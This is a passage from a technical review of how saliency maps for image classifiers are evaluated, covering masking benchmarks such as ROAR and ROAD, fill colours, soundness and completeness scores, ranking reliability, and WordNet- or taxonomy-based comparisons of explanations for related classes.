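Sums of logits and sums of probabilities can still disagree. The toy classifier has logits of 5 for tabby, 3 for Siamese and 1 for bus, which gives the two cats a combined probability of 0.984. If a pixel raises the tabby logit to 6 and lowers the Siamese logit to 2, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.993. But the sum of the cat logits stays at 8, so a gradient method working on that sum would assign the pixel no importance. The proposal to set a multi-hot vector and apply existing methods doesn't specify which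 sum to use.

Ghidini and colleagues expect the same idea to explain contrasts, such as why the classifier chose tabby over Siamese. One way would be to put a 1 at tabby and a −1 at Siamese, so that a gradient method explains the difference between the two logits. Ghidini and colleagues give no procedure for judging whether a superclass map or a contrast map is good. The trajectory test can't do this as it stands, because it follows a single top-1 label and measures its distance from a single correct label.

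Finally, they suggest following WordNet's "part of" links, from a cat to its paws and tail, as well as its "is a kind of" links. Perotti pursued this with other co-authors in *HOLMES* (Dibitonto, Garcea and colleagues, 2023), which inspects image classifiers using holonyms and meronyms, the linguistic terms for wholes and their parts.

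## What masking does to the image and to the score

Masking removes evidence from an image, but it also produces an image unlike any in the training data and leaves a hole whose outline can suggest a class. Either side effect could change the label from "tabby" to "school bus", whatever the saliency map highlighted. The assumption behind masking tests, that a changed label means the masked pixels held evidence for the old one, can therefore be wrong.

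### Images unlike the training data

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a classifier loses because masked images are unfamiliar to it. Their ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the mean colour. When they trained new networks from scratch on photographs masked this way, the networks classified 63.53% of such photographs correctly. The remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information a network needs, so the original network must have failed mainly because it had not learned to handle such images.

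Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore retrains the network after masking:

1. Make a map of every training and test photograph with the explanation method under test.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels in every photograph with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered training photographs and measure its accuracy on the altered test photographs.
4. Repeat for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, with five training runs at each level.

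A good method makes accuracy fall quickly. Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, removing features in this order sharply reduced a linear model's accuracy, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only the four informative ones remained.

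On ImageNet and two other photograph collections, vanilla gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random order. They did no better than a Sobel filter, which marks the edges in a picture without using the network. All three had appeared to work when the network was not retrained. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly beat random order. Both make 15 maps from noisy copies of the photograph, which SmoothGrad-Squared combines by averaging their squares and VarGrad by taking their variance.

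This casts doubt on the tabby ranking of Ghidini and colleagues, who did not retrain and who placed vanilla gradient and guided backpropagation second and third. It doesn't prove the ranking wrong, because the network ROAR retrains is not the one the maps explain. Suppose the original network recognises cats by the left ear alone. A faithful map marks the left ear, but a retrained network can learn to use the right one, so its accuracy barely drops. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features and answer that accuracy should drop sharply once all of them are removed. Tomsett and colleagues also point out that ROAR can only score a method over a whole dataset, not an individual map.

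### Class information in the shape of the hole

Retraining also lets the network learn from the holes. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that the positions of the missing pixels are an extra cue for a retrained model. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of the picture. A good map covers the object, so the hole is always on the object's side. The retrained network can use the hole's position to get the answer, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

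They describe the leak with mutual information, written $I(a;b)$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For class $C$, mask $M$ and masked image $x'$,

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The test is meant to measure $I(C;x'\mid M)$, the class information in the surviving pixels. $I(C;M)$ is the class information in the mask alone, and $I(C;M\mid x')$ is what the mask would add once the masked image is known. If one fixed colour fills the hole, the mask is visible in the image, so $I(C;M\mid x')$ is zero and does not offset the leak $I(C;M)$.

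A mask alone can leak a great deal of information about an image's class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks without any pixel values, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the masks came from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

ROAD (remove and debias) makes the masked region hard to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four direct neighbours by 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones by 1/12 each. When missing pixels are adjacent, their values depend on one another, so ROAD solves for them together. It also adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect exact averages.

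Rong and colleagues then ranked eight variants of Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation under different test settings and computed the rank correlation between the resulting rankings. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Interpolated fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first vs least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
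| Most important first vs least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With vs without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With vs without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD skips retraining because, with interpolation, it barely changes the ranking. Scoring one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR. It is hard to see how anyone could rely on rankings that correlate at 0.01, though tests that agree could still all be wrong.

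### Masks that produce a wrong label

The trajectory test does not retrain the network, so the network cannot learn to infer the class from the shape of the masked regions. That shape can still affect its output, as Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues showed in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022). Their network gave a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird a probability of at least 0.99 for "bird" and at most 0.00001 for "frog". When they searched for the pixels that would best support "frog" and revealed them in order on a grey canvas, the area under the curve for "frog" was 0.71. A similar search on a photograph of a ship produced an area of 0.18 for "cat".

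In logic, a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it cannot prove a false one. Gupta and colleagues apply the same pair of requirements to saliency methods. Let $f$ be the probability of a label on the intact photograph, and $g$ the insertion area on a grey canvas for a map made for that label. Leaving out small thresholds that deal with negligible probabilities, the scores are

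$$\text{completeness}=\min\left(\frac{g}{f},1\right),\qquad \text{soundness}=\min\left(\frac{f}{g},1\right).$$

Completeness is low if the map fails to recover a label the network rated as likely. Soundness is low if the map makes a label seem much more likely than the network rated it. Each photograph receives its lowest score over all labels.

In one example, the network gives a photograph a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". A mask-learning method with a weak smoothness penalty gets areas under the insertion curve of 0.70 for "desk" and 0.29 for "desktop computer", and a version with a stronger penalty gets 0.65 and 0.15. The weak penalty scores higher on ordinary insertion, which measures only "desk". But it more than doubles the probability of "desktop computer", so its soundness is 0.44, compared with 0.89 for the stronger penalty. On 1,000 photographs from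 ten ImageNet classes, the stronger penalty lowered completeness slightly, from 0.87 to 0.84, and raised soundness from 0.65 to 0.84.

A method can easily score well on soundness by making one map for the top label and returning it for every other label, because it then never produces a map that supports a wrong label. One of the earlier methods in the comparison does this, and its soundness of 0.84 ties for the highest. LRP and vanilla gradient could benefit in the same way, since they highlighted the ladybug whatever class Ghidini and colleagues asked about. Gupta and colleagues therefore also check completeness for the labels other than the top one, where methods that reuse one map do badly.

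Soundness treats all wrong labels alike, but a class hierarchy could help distinguish them. If a mask hides a tabby's coat and the network predicts "Siamese", the visible face and ears may be fair evidence for either breed. A mask that makes the network predict "school bus" from the same photograph is much more suspicious. Weighting each soundness failure by the Wu-Palmer distance between the wrong label and the correct one would penalize the second mask more.

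### Blurred maps and scattered ones

The shape of the mask also affects which explanation methods score best. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo ran ROAR on bird photographs with two masks that did not depend on the network. The retrained network reached 71.0% accuracy after they removed half of the pixels at random, but 28.2% after they removed a single random rectangle covering half of the picture. At 90% removal, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%.

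They then blurred saliency maps before using them to mask photographs. Blurring needs no access to the network, so it cannot add information about the network. ROAR scores nevertheless improved in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, and ROAD scores improved in 78 of 81. Grad-CAM maps, which are already coarse, gave inconclusive results. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported a similar effect, in which smoothing its maps brought their ROAR result level with Grad-CAM's.

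Song and colleagues also prove that a less informative map can get a better ROAR score. In their example, an image has two pixels, and the class depends only on the first. If a bad network relies on the second pixel, a faithful map marks that pixel, but masking it leaves the class fully readable from the first. A map that always marks the first pixel gets a better score, although it is wrong about this network. ROAR favors maps that mark the pixels that are informative in the data, which may not be the pixels the network used.

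This casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker ones removed scattered pixels, so some of the two methods' advantage may come from the shape of the removed region.

Without retraining, fine-grained methods seem to have the advantage instead, such as the three that led the tabby table. This may be because masked specks disrupt a network that was never trained on them, whereas a retrained network learns to use the pixels between the specks and is hurt more by a solid hole. If so, scatter in a map raises its rank without retraining and lowers it with retraining, for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness.

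### Grey, blur and interpolation

Even the choice of fill colour can change which saliency method ranks first. Tomsett and colleagues masked pixels in CIFAR-10 images, starting with the most important. When they filled the masked pixels with the dataset's mean colour, gradient times input (each pixel's value times its gradient) ranked first. When they used random colours, the top method was SHAP, which divides credit among pixels by a rule from game theory.

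Newer networks and methods have not removed the problem. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, introduced SEAMS, a method that searches for a small set of pixels sufficient to preserve a network's output. They placed the selected pixels on a grey background and on a blurred copy of the photograph, and recorded the probability of the class:

| Photograph | Grey background | Blurred background |
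|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 0.341 | 0.932 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 0.261 | 1.000 |
| Carousel | 0.967 | 0.968 |
| Mean of ten photographs | 0.682 | 0.934 |

Trędowicz and colleagues regard the grey figures as conservative because SEAMS chose the pixels while their surroundings were blurred. That is reasonable, but the blurred background also shows a rough dog-coloured shape in the right position, so the selected pixels may not account for all of the 0.932. The carousel result is reassuring because the selected pixels were enough on either background.

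The fill also changed their ranking of ten explanation methods on ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier. They removed the least important pixels first, so a better map keeps the probability high for longer. Switching the fill from the mean colour to ROAD's interpolation moved Integrated Gradients from eighth to first, gradient times input from ninth to third, and SEAMS from first to second.

One reason may be that interpolation can rebuild a picture from evenly scattered pixels. As a control, Trędowicz and colleagues kept a random 10% of the pixels and interpolated the rest. A smaller transformer then gave the correct class an average probability of 51.6%, compared with 28.3% when they kept the 10% chosen by Integrated Gradients and 13.5% when they kept a solid box in the centre. So ROAD hides the removed pixels better than grey does, but it also favours scattered pixels when most of the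 image is gone.

### How steady the rankings are

Tomsett and colleagues also asked whether different photographs lead to the same ranking of methods. They treated each photograph as a judge and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every photograph produces the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random. Researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable.

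Over 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, the highest alpha was 0.48 with an edge detector among the methods and 0.37 without it. The edge detector's rank was more consistent across photographs than those of the other methods. Removing the least important pixels first reversed the overall ranking and put the edge detector among the best. The scores also depended on the class in the photograph, with frogs differing from the other classes, which is another reason not to generalise from a thousand photographs of tabbies. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and present their results as a warning about what can happen. Alpha would be easy to compute for the roughly 6,000 tabby trajectories, since it needs no further masking.

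Unreliable rankings are not unique to masking, as Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) found in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*. They put four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two of them from the class being explained, and measured what share of a map's positive importance fell on those two. These are the alphas for the resulting rankings of eight methods:

| Photographs in the mosaics | ResNet-50 | VGG-11 |
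|---|---|---|
| Tabby and sports car | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Bernese and Greater Swiss mountain dogs | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Classes from all of ImageNet | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The ranking is fairly steady for a cat and a car but close to random for two similar breeds. That is a problem for hierarchy-based scores, which are supposed to work for small semantic differences as well as large ones. The ranking also depends on the network. Across ImageNet, LIME had the best average score on ResNet-50 but the fifth best on VGG-11.

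A ranking of methods can be consistent and still be wrong. Fresz and colleagues computed a second score, the share of importance on the other two photographs that is negative. For the dog mosaics on ResNet-50, this score had an alpha of 0.96 over the four methods that can produce negative values. But one of these methods produces hardly any negative values, so it may come last every time regardless of how well it tells the breeds apart.

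### When the jump comes from the fill

In plain deletion, a strange-looking fill lowers the probability of "tabby" and makes a map look somewhat better than it is. A WordNet score can exaggerate this effect. If the network's prediction for a badly damaged image has little to do with the photograph, it will usually be far from "tabby", because few of the 1,000 classes are close to "tabby". The trajectory test would then give its best scores to the maps that disrupt the network's predictions soonest.

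Suppose one saliency map for an image of a tabby marks a compact area and another marks scattered pixels. In this invented example, the score is the average similarity to "tabby" over the run, so lower is better. As before, Siamese has a similarity of 0.94 to "tabby" and school bus has 0.31.

| Pixels masked | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact map, either fill | tabby | tabby | Siamese | school bus | school bus | school bus | 0.643 |
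| Scattered map, grey | tabby | school bus | school bus | school bus | school bus | school bus | 0.379 |
| Scattered map, interpolated | tabby | tabby | tabby | tabby | Siamese | school bus | 0.919 |

Filling the masked pixels with grey leaves specks that disrupt the network's prediction at once, so the scattered map easily beats the compact one. Interpolating them instead makes the cat visible again, and the scattered map loses by slightly more than it won by with grey. The compact map scores 0.643 with both fills. At 100% masking, no pixels remain to interpolate from, so both fills end in plain grey.

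The labels are made up, but the size of the effect is realistic. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with grey, Hooker and colleagues' network classified 0.5% of photographs correctly. When a random 90% were filled in by interpolation, the transformer in the SEAMS paper gave the correct class an average probability of 51.6%. The figures aren't directly comparable because the networks and measures differ, but a gap this large is more than enough to reverse a ranking.

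### Controls

The simplest control is to mask pixels in random order. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison, a random map scored 0.45 on deletion, where lower is better. It beat their method, which scored 0.50, and two of the five earlier methods. On insertion, a plain blob in the centre of the image matched their method at 0.74. They conclude that deletion carries little signal on these datasets.

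Random pixels are not a fair baseline for every map, however, because Song and colleagues' rectangles did much more damage after retraining. A map that the same method made for a different photograph would be a better match, since it has the same texture as the real one. If real maps change the label no faster than these borrowed ones, the method's score comes from the shape of its maps. Borrowing the map from a photograph of another tabby makes this a demanding comparison, because both cats are probably in the middle of the frame.

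Repeating the test with several fills is also straightforward, and Elisha and colleagues checked their own scores this way. A sensible minimum for trajectories would be grey, blur and interpolation. If two methods rank in a different order under different fills, the test has not shown which is better, and averaging the results would hide the disagreement.

Retraining takes much more computation. At Hooker and colleagues' settings, the six methods in the tabby experiment would need 150 training runs on ImageNet. The labels would also come from new networks, so they would show what can be predicted from the remaining pixels, not what InceptionV3 had relied on. One compromise would be to train a single network on photographs with random holes of many shapes and sizes, then make and test the maps on that network. Masked images would resemble its training data, and the maps would explain the network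 being tested, although the results might not apply to networks trained normally.

A trajectory test should also record the label that the network gives to a blank image. Hooker and colleagues argue that a fill colour is uninformative only if the network has learned to treat it that way, and an ordinary classifier has to give a grey rectangle one of its 1,000 labels. For a blur fill, the equivalent is the fully blurred photograph, which the network may still label a cat. If a half-masked tabby jumps to the blank-image label, the fill is a likely cause, whereas a jump to "studio couch" in a photograph that contains a couch is easier to attribute to the map. In the invented trajectories above, the blank-image label is school bus, and the move to it accounts for 0.63 of the total distance of 0.69, so the score depends almost entirely on when that move happens.

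## Comparing explanations for near and distant classes

A test can avoid the fill colours and unnatural-looking holes that come with masking by leaving the image intact and comparing the explanations for two classes on it. Classes that are close in the hierarchy should get similar explanations, and unrelated classes should get different ones.

The best-known reason for wanting such a test comes from Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog. One explains "Siberian husky" and the other explains "transverse flute", but they look essentially the same. Rudin argues that a map can show which part of a picture a network uses without showing how the network uses it. Rudin also objects to the practice of publishing maps only for the correct class. Maps tend to highlight edges whatever the class,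 so a reader who sees only the husky map may conclude that the map and the classifier both make sense, when neither does.

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, measured how much saliency maps depend on the class being explained, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. For each photograph, they mapped the classes that VGG-16 considered most and least likely, then computed the rank correlation between the two maps. In one example, these classes are a Cardigan Welsh corgi and a black widow spider. The picture contains no spider, so the spider map should be uninformative and the correlation should be near zero. Guided backpropagation produced correlations close to 1. Grad-CAM and other methods that add up signed contributions produced negative correlations, which Rebuffi and colleagues attribute to the network having learned opposite relationships for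 the two classes.

*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) writes this kind of score as

$$\mathrm{CS}=\mathrm{sim}\big(E_{c_{\max}},\,E_{c_{\min}}\big),$$

where $E_c$ is the map for class $c$ and "sim" is any similarity measure, such as a correlation. The formula uses only the two extremes, so it catches a method that ignores the class altogether but can't show whether a map changes by a suitable amount when the second class is another breed of corgi. (*CASE* (2025) compares the top two predicted classes instead.) A taxonomy offers a whole range of second classes, from siblings to strangers.

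### Forty-eight million comparisons

Perotti, who co-authored the WordNet masking test, returned to class hierarchies four years later in *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* (Perotti, Bertolotto and colleagues, 2023). The paper uses CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The dataset's makers sorted the classes into 20 superclasses of five, such as "trees", which contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. The paper's hierarchy merges the 20 superclasses into 8 groups, then 4, then 2, then a single root. The distance between two classes is the number of levels up to their lowest shared ancestor. Maple and oak are at distance 1, and two classes that meet only at the root are at distance 5.

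They explained all 100 classes on each of the 10,000 test photographs and compared every map with the map for the correct class. Ideally, they write, the similarity of two maps would be proportional to the closeness of the two classes. They made the maps with vanilla gradient (which they call saliency), gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients. Since there is no agreed way to compare two maps, they used four distances:

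- **Mean absolute difference** averages the size of the difference between the maps over all pixels.
- **Deletion curve distance** removes pixels from both maps in the order given by the correct class's map, adds up what is left of each map at every step, and compares the two resulting curves. Despite the name, it never runs the classifier.
- **Spearman distance** uses the rank correlation between the maps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
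- **Progressive binarisation** takes a series of thresholds from the correct class's map, turns both maps into black-and-white masks at each threshold, and checks how far the masks overlap.

The Spearman distance ignores how strong a map is, but the other three distances do not. Suppose four pixels have scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the correct class's map and half those scores in another class's map. Both maps rank the pixels identically, but the mean absolute difference is 1.25. At a threshold of 2.5, the first mask contains two pixels and the second contains none. A distant class's map could therefore count as different only because it is fainter overall. Perotti and colleagues mention no rescaling that would prevent this, though they show all four distances for Integrated Gradients and describe the same overall pattern.

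Four models, three explanation methods and four distances give 48 million comparisons, a million for each combination. Of each million, 10,000 compare a map with itself, 40,000 compare classes in the same superclass and 950,000 compare classes in different ones. The total makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because all the comparisons come from the same 10,000 photographs and 100 classes. Perotti and colleagues show the distributions as violin plots and describe the differences in words, without a significance test. They could run one on the existing maps by moving the 100 classes to random places in the tree, recalculating the gap between near and distant classes, and repeating this many times. The real tree should give a larger gap than nearly all the shuffled ones.

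### Labels that give partial credit to relatives

The four classifiers differ in how much they learned about relations between classes. The standard model is a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network, trained on one-hot labels.

*Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (Garg, Sani and Anand, 2022) introduced HAF. It has a separate classifier for each level of the tree, all sharing the same features. The finest classifier learns from one-hot labels. Each coarser one learns to match the sums of the finer probabilities below it, so that its probability for "trees" matches the total for maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. Another training term pushes apart the predictions for photographs from different broad groups, and a further term aligns each broad class's weights with those of its members.

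The other two models learned from what Perotti and colleagues call semantically augmented labels. If $\bar y$ is the one-hot label of a class and $\tilde y$ lists its similarity to every class, the augmented label is

$$\dot y=\beta\,\bar y+(1-\beta)\,\tilde y .$$

For HT-AL the similarities come from the taxonomy. Perotti and colleagues write each class's path up the tree as a string of five one-hot vectors, one per level below the root, and take the dot product of two strings. This simply counts the levels that two classes share. With their chosen $\beta$ of 0.4, the label for a maple photograph has these weights:

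| Class | Maple | Distance 1 (such as oak) | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 | Distance 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared levels | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight in the label | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

Dividing the whole row by its total would turn the weights into probabilities and leave their proportions unchanged.

WE-AL gets its similarities from GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words that appear in similar contexts lie close together. GloVe places "sea" near "shark" and "whale", although the taxonomy places it far from both. WE-AL does not use the taxonomy, and its $\beta$ is 0.7.

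All four models classify about equally well. Mistake severity in the table below is the average distance, in tree levels, between the predicted and correct class when the model is wrong. The last column describes the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input on the original two-level grouping.

| Model | Top-1 error | Mistake severity | Maps differ more for distant classes? |
|---|---|---|---|
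| Standard | 22.5% | 2.36 | Some baseline difference |
| HAF | 22.4% | 2.25 | No |
| HT-AL | 22.7% | 2.22 | Yes, most clearly |
| WE-AL | 22.2% | 2.31 | Yes, less clearly |

Perotti and colleagues attribute the standard model's baseline to similar classes looking alike. Vanilla gradient showed no taxonomy-related difference on any of the four models.

On the full five-level tree, HT-AL's maps changed very little between distances 1 and 4, then changed sharply at distance 5. Perotti and colleagues call this curious and link it to two large blocks in a comparison of the model's internal features for different photographs. The labels may be enough to explain it. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is lowest when the predicted probabilities are proportional to the label weights, so the ideal logits are the logarithms of those weights plus a constant. Up to that constant, the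 ideal logits for distances 1 to 4 are 0.88, 0.59, 0.18 and −0.51. At distance 5 the weight is zero, so the ideal logit is minus infinity. Training therefore favors modest differences within each half of the tree and an unlimited difference between the halves. Labels with small but non-zero weights for the far half might well produce a smoother gradation.

### A score for the method or for the model?

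The values in the table's last column differ between models even when the explanation method is the same. The test is evidently sensitive to the classifier, and for some methods it may measure little else.

Suppose the classifier's last layer is linear, as it usually is, so that the logit of class $c$ is a weighted sum of internal features $h_j$:

$$S_c=\sum_j w_{cj}h_j+b_c .$$

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are both linear in the output they explain. If $R_j$ is the map that such a method would produce for feature $j$ alone, then the map for a class's logit is $\sum_j w_{cj}R_j$, and the maps for maple and oak differ by

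$$\sum_j\,(w_{\text{maple},j}-w_{\text{oak},j})\,R_j .$$

Two classes with similar weights get similar maps, even if every $R_j$ is wrong. For example, one could give each feature a fixed map of random noise and sum these maps using the classifier's weights. The resulting "explanations" for maple and oak would resemble each other but not the one for rocket. This meaningless method would pass the test on any model that has more similar weights for classes closer together in the hierarchy.

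A model's weights can show whether its classes follow a hierarchy. *Semantic Depth Matters* (2025) uses the last-layer weights as class templates and relates the similarities between classes to the depth of their shared ancestors in a concept hierarchy. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the same comparison would show how much of the pattern in the saliency maps is already present in the weights.

HAF makes less severe mistakes than the standard model, and its features form tighter clusters at every level of the tree, so it has learned something about the taxonomy. Yet its maps differ as much between near classes as between distant ones. One possible reason is that its finest classifier still learns from one-hot labels, which assign zero to both oak and rocket on a photograph of a maple. HT-AL's labels reward it for raising its score for oak on that photograph. The maps explain the 100 fine-grained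 outputs, so they would reflect this difference even if both models had organised their features similarly.

The failure of vanilla gradient is better evidence about a method, because the other two methods did find a difference on HT-AL. Perotti and colleagues used the implementation in Captum, a software library of explanation methods, which returns the absolute value of the gradient unless the user switches this off. For example, two pixels might have gradients of 2 and −1 for maple, 1.8 and −0.9 for oak, and −2 and 1 for rocket. The rocket map is then the exact opposite of the maple map, but taking absolute values makes these two maps identical, and only the oak map differs. Rebuffi and colleagues found negative correlations, which suggest that opposite signs are common for unrelated classes, so dropping the sign could easily hide the taxonomy. This would be a fault in the maps, but changing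 a single setting in the software might fix it.

### What the taxonomy-trained model can show

HT-AL learned from the same tree that the test used to score its maps. This is reasonable for Perotti and colleagues' purpose, which was to find out whether augmented labels affect explanations, and they appear to. It would be circular to take the result as evidence that Integrated Gradients is faithful, or that the taxonomy describes how classifiers generally work. WE-AL's weaker result is less circular because that model was not trained on the tree, but some circularity remains because word vectors and taxonomies agree about many pairs of classes.

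Training on a known hierarchy can still be useful as a positive control, and it made vanilla gradient's failure informative. A stricter control would train a model on a scrambled tree in which maple's siblings are, for example, rocket, shark, lamp and bus. If the maps then followed the scrambled tree, visual resemblance could not be the reason. But the random-noise method would also pass this test, so the test would only rule out methods whose maps don't reflect what the model has learned.

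Checking whether a saliency map highlights the right pixels requires an image in which the evidence for each class is known. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) observe in *Do Explanations Explain?* that a model may use the same features for different classes in natural images, so they made their own images. Starting from random noise, they optimised a patch of pixels until it activated class A in an ImageNet classifier without changing the output for class B. Another version has two patches, one for each class, and removing either patch leaves the other class's output unchanged.

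They then explained both classes. Lower scores are better in both columns. With two patches, a score of 0 means the map moves entirely from one patch to the other, and 1 means the two maps are the same. With one patch, the score is a correlation, and a high value means the method tends to mark the patch even for the class that the patch does not affect.

| Method | Two patches | One patch |
|---|---|---|
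| Grad-CAM | 0.176 | 0.050 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.344 | 0.759 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.469 | 0.684 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.555 | 0.979 |
| FullGrad | 0.931 | 0.951 |

Integrated Gradients followed the taxonomy on HT-AL, but here it often marks a patch that has no influence on the class it is explaining. These results are compatible because a map can change with the class to about the right degree and still include pixels that have no influence on that class.

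Khakzar and colleagues' images consist of patches on a background of noise and look nothing like photographs, so Grad-CAM may not do as well on a photograph of a real maple. Their design also covers only classes that share no evidence. Researchers could presumably add a third patch that activates both maple and oak, which would let them set the amount of shared evidence instead of inferring it from the class hierarchy.

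### Whether siblings should have similar maps

Perotti and colleagues' ideal that close classes should get similar maps is also disputable. *Finer-CAM* (2025) is based on nearly the opposite view, that explanations for visually similar classes, such as related bird species, should emphasise the distinctions between them. It therefore explains the difference between the logits of the target class and a similar class, instead of the target's logit alone.

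A method of this kind would do very badly on the taxonomy test. Wang and Wang proposed one in 2022 that subtracts from a class's map a weighted mixture of the maps for the other classes:

$$\phi^{t}-\sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\,\phi^{s},\qquad \alpha_s=\frac{\exp S_s}{\sum_{k\neq t}\exp S_k}.$$

Here $\phi^t$ is the ordinary map for class $t$ and $S_s$ is the logit of class $s$. For most gradient-based methods, this is the same (up to a constant factor) as explaining the probability of $t$ instead of its logit. In the toy classifier with logits of 5 for tabby, 3 for Siamese and 1 for bus, the new tabby map is the ordinary tabby map minus 0.88 times the ordinary Siamese map and 0.12 times the ordinary bus map. The new Siamese map is the ordinary Siamese map minus 0.98 times the ordinary tabby map and 0.02 times the ordinary bus map. The two new maps are nearly negatives of each other, although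 the classes are siblings.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments on photographs of birds. They chose pictures for which the classifier's second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. The ordinary maps for the top two species were very similar, while the contrastive maps were almost complementary.

Blurring guided by the contrastive maps also had a larger effect on the classifier. Eriksson and colleagues rescaled the top two species' probabilities to add up to one. Blurring everything except the regions that Grad-CAM marked in favour of the second choice raised that species' average share from 0.288 to 0.461. With the contrastive version of Grad-CAM and the same number of blurred pixels, it rose to 0.759. Blurring has the side effects of any masking, but they affected both versions.

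So a large heatmap distance between sibling classes is a fault if the map is meant to show why the classifier chose tabby, but may be desirable if it is meant to show why the classifier chose tabby rather than Siamese. This difference is easy to overlook because explaining probabilities instead of logits can be enough to turn the first kind of map into the second. Perotti and colleagues write only that they explained every output neuron, without specifying logits or probabilities.

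### From heatmaps to concepts

Contrastive concept importance, a method from July 2026, puts the "rather than" question first and uses WordNet to check the answers. It doesn't produce a heatmap. It explains a decision with concepts, which are recurring visual patterns that an algorithm extracts from the network's internal activity on photographs of the target class. For beagles a concept might correspond to a drooping ear or a patch of brown and white coat. Each concept receives a signed score for its contribution to the margin

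$$M_{a,b}=z_a-z_b ,$$

where $z_a$ is the logit of the target and $z_b$ is the logit of the foil, the class that the target is contrasted with.

The score is the concept's effect on the target logit minus its effect on the foil logit. When the target is a beagle and the foil an English foxhound, a concept that matters a lot for "beagle" can raise both logits, so much of its effect on the margin cancels out. Less of it cancels out when the foil is a Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with a beagle less often.

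To test whether the top-ranked concepts really concern the choice between target and foil, the method's developers moved the foil step by step away from the target in WordNet. They used a ResNet-50 network with ten concepts per class, and did this for 12 target classes. For each foil they removed the two concepts with the highest contrastive scores and measured how much the margin changed:

$$\Delta_{\text{fine}}=|\Delta M_{a,b}| .$$

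They compared this with the change in a broader contrast, such as dogs against everything else. For a group of classes $G$, the group score is a log-sum-exp, and the group margin is the difference between the scores of the group and of all the remaining classes:

$$Z_G=\log\sum_{k\in G}\exp z_k,\qquad M_{G,\text{rest}}=Z_G-Z_{\text{rest}} .$$

This margin is the log-odds of the group, that is, the logarithm of the total probability of all dogs divided by the total probability of everything else. The definition settles a question that Ghidini and colleagues left open with their multi-hot vector, namely whether to add up logits or probabilities. If $\Delta_{\text{group}}$ is the absolute change in the group margin, the specificity score is

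$$S_{\text{spec}}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{fine}}}{\Delta_{\text{fine}}+\Delta_{\text{group}}+\varepsilon},$$

with a tiny $\varepsilon$ to avoid division by zero. A score near 1 means that removing the concepts changed the choice between target and foil and left the broad group alone. At 0.5 the two effects are equal, and a score near 0 means that the concepts mostly carried evidence for the group.

Here is an invented example with four classes. The photograph shows a beagle, and someone removes two concepts that support "beagle".

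| Logits | Beagle | English foxhound | Tabby | School bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 8 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| After removal | 5 | 5 | 4.8 | 1 |

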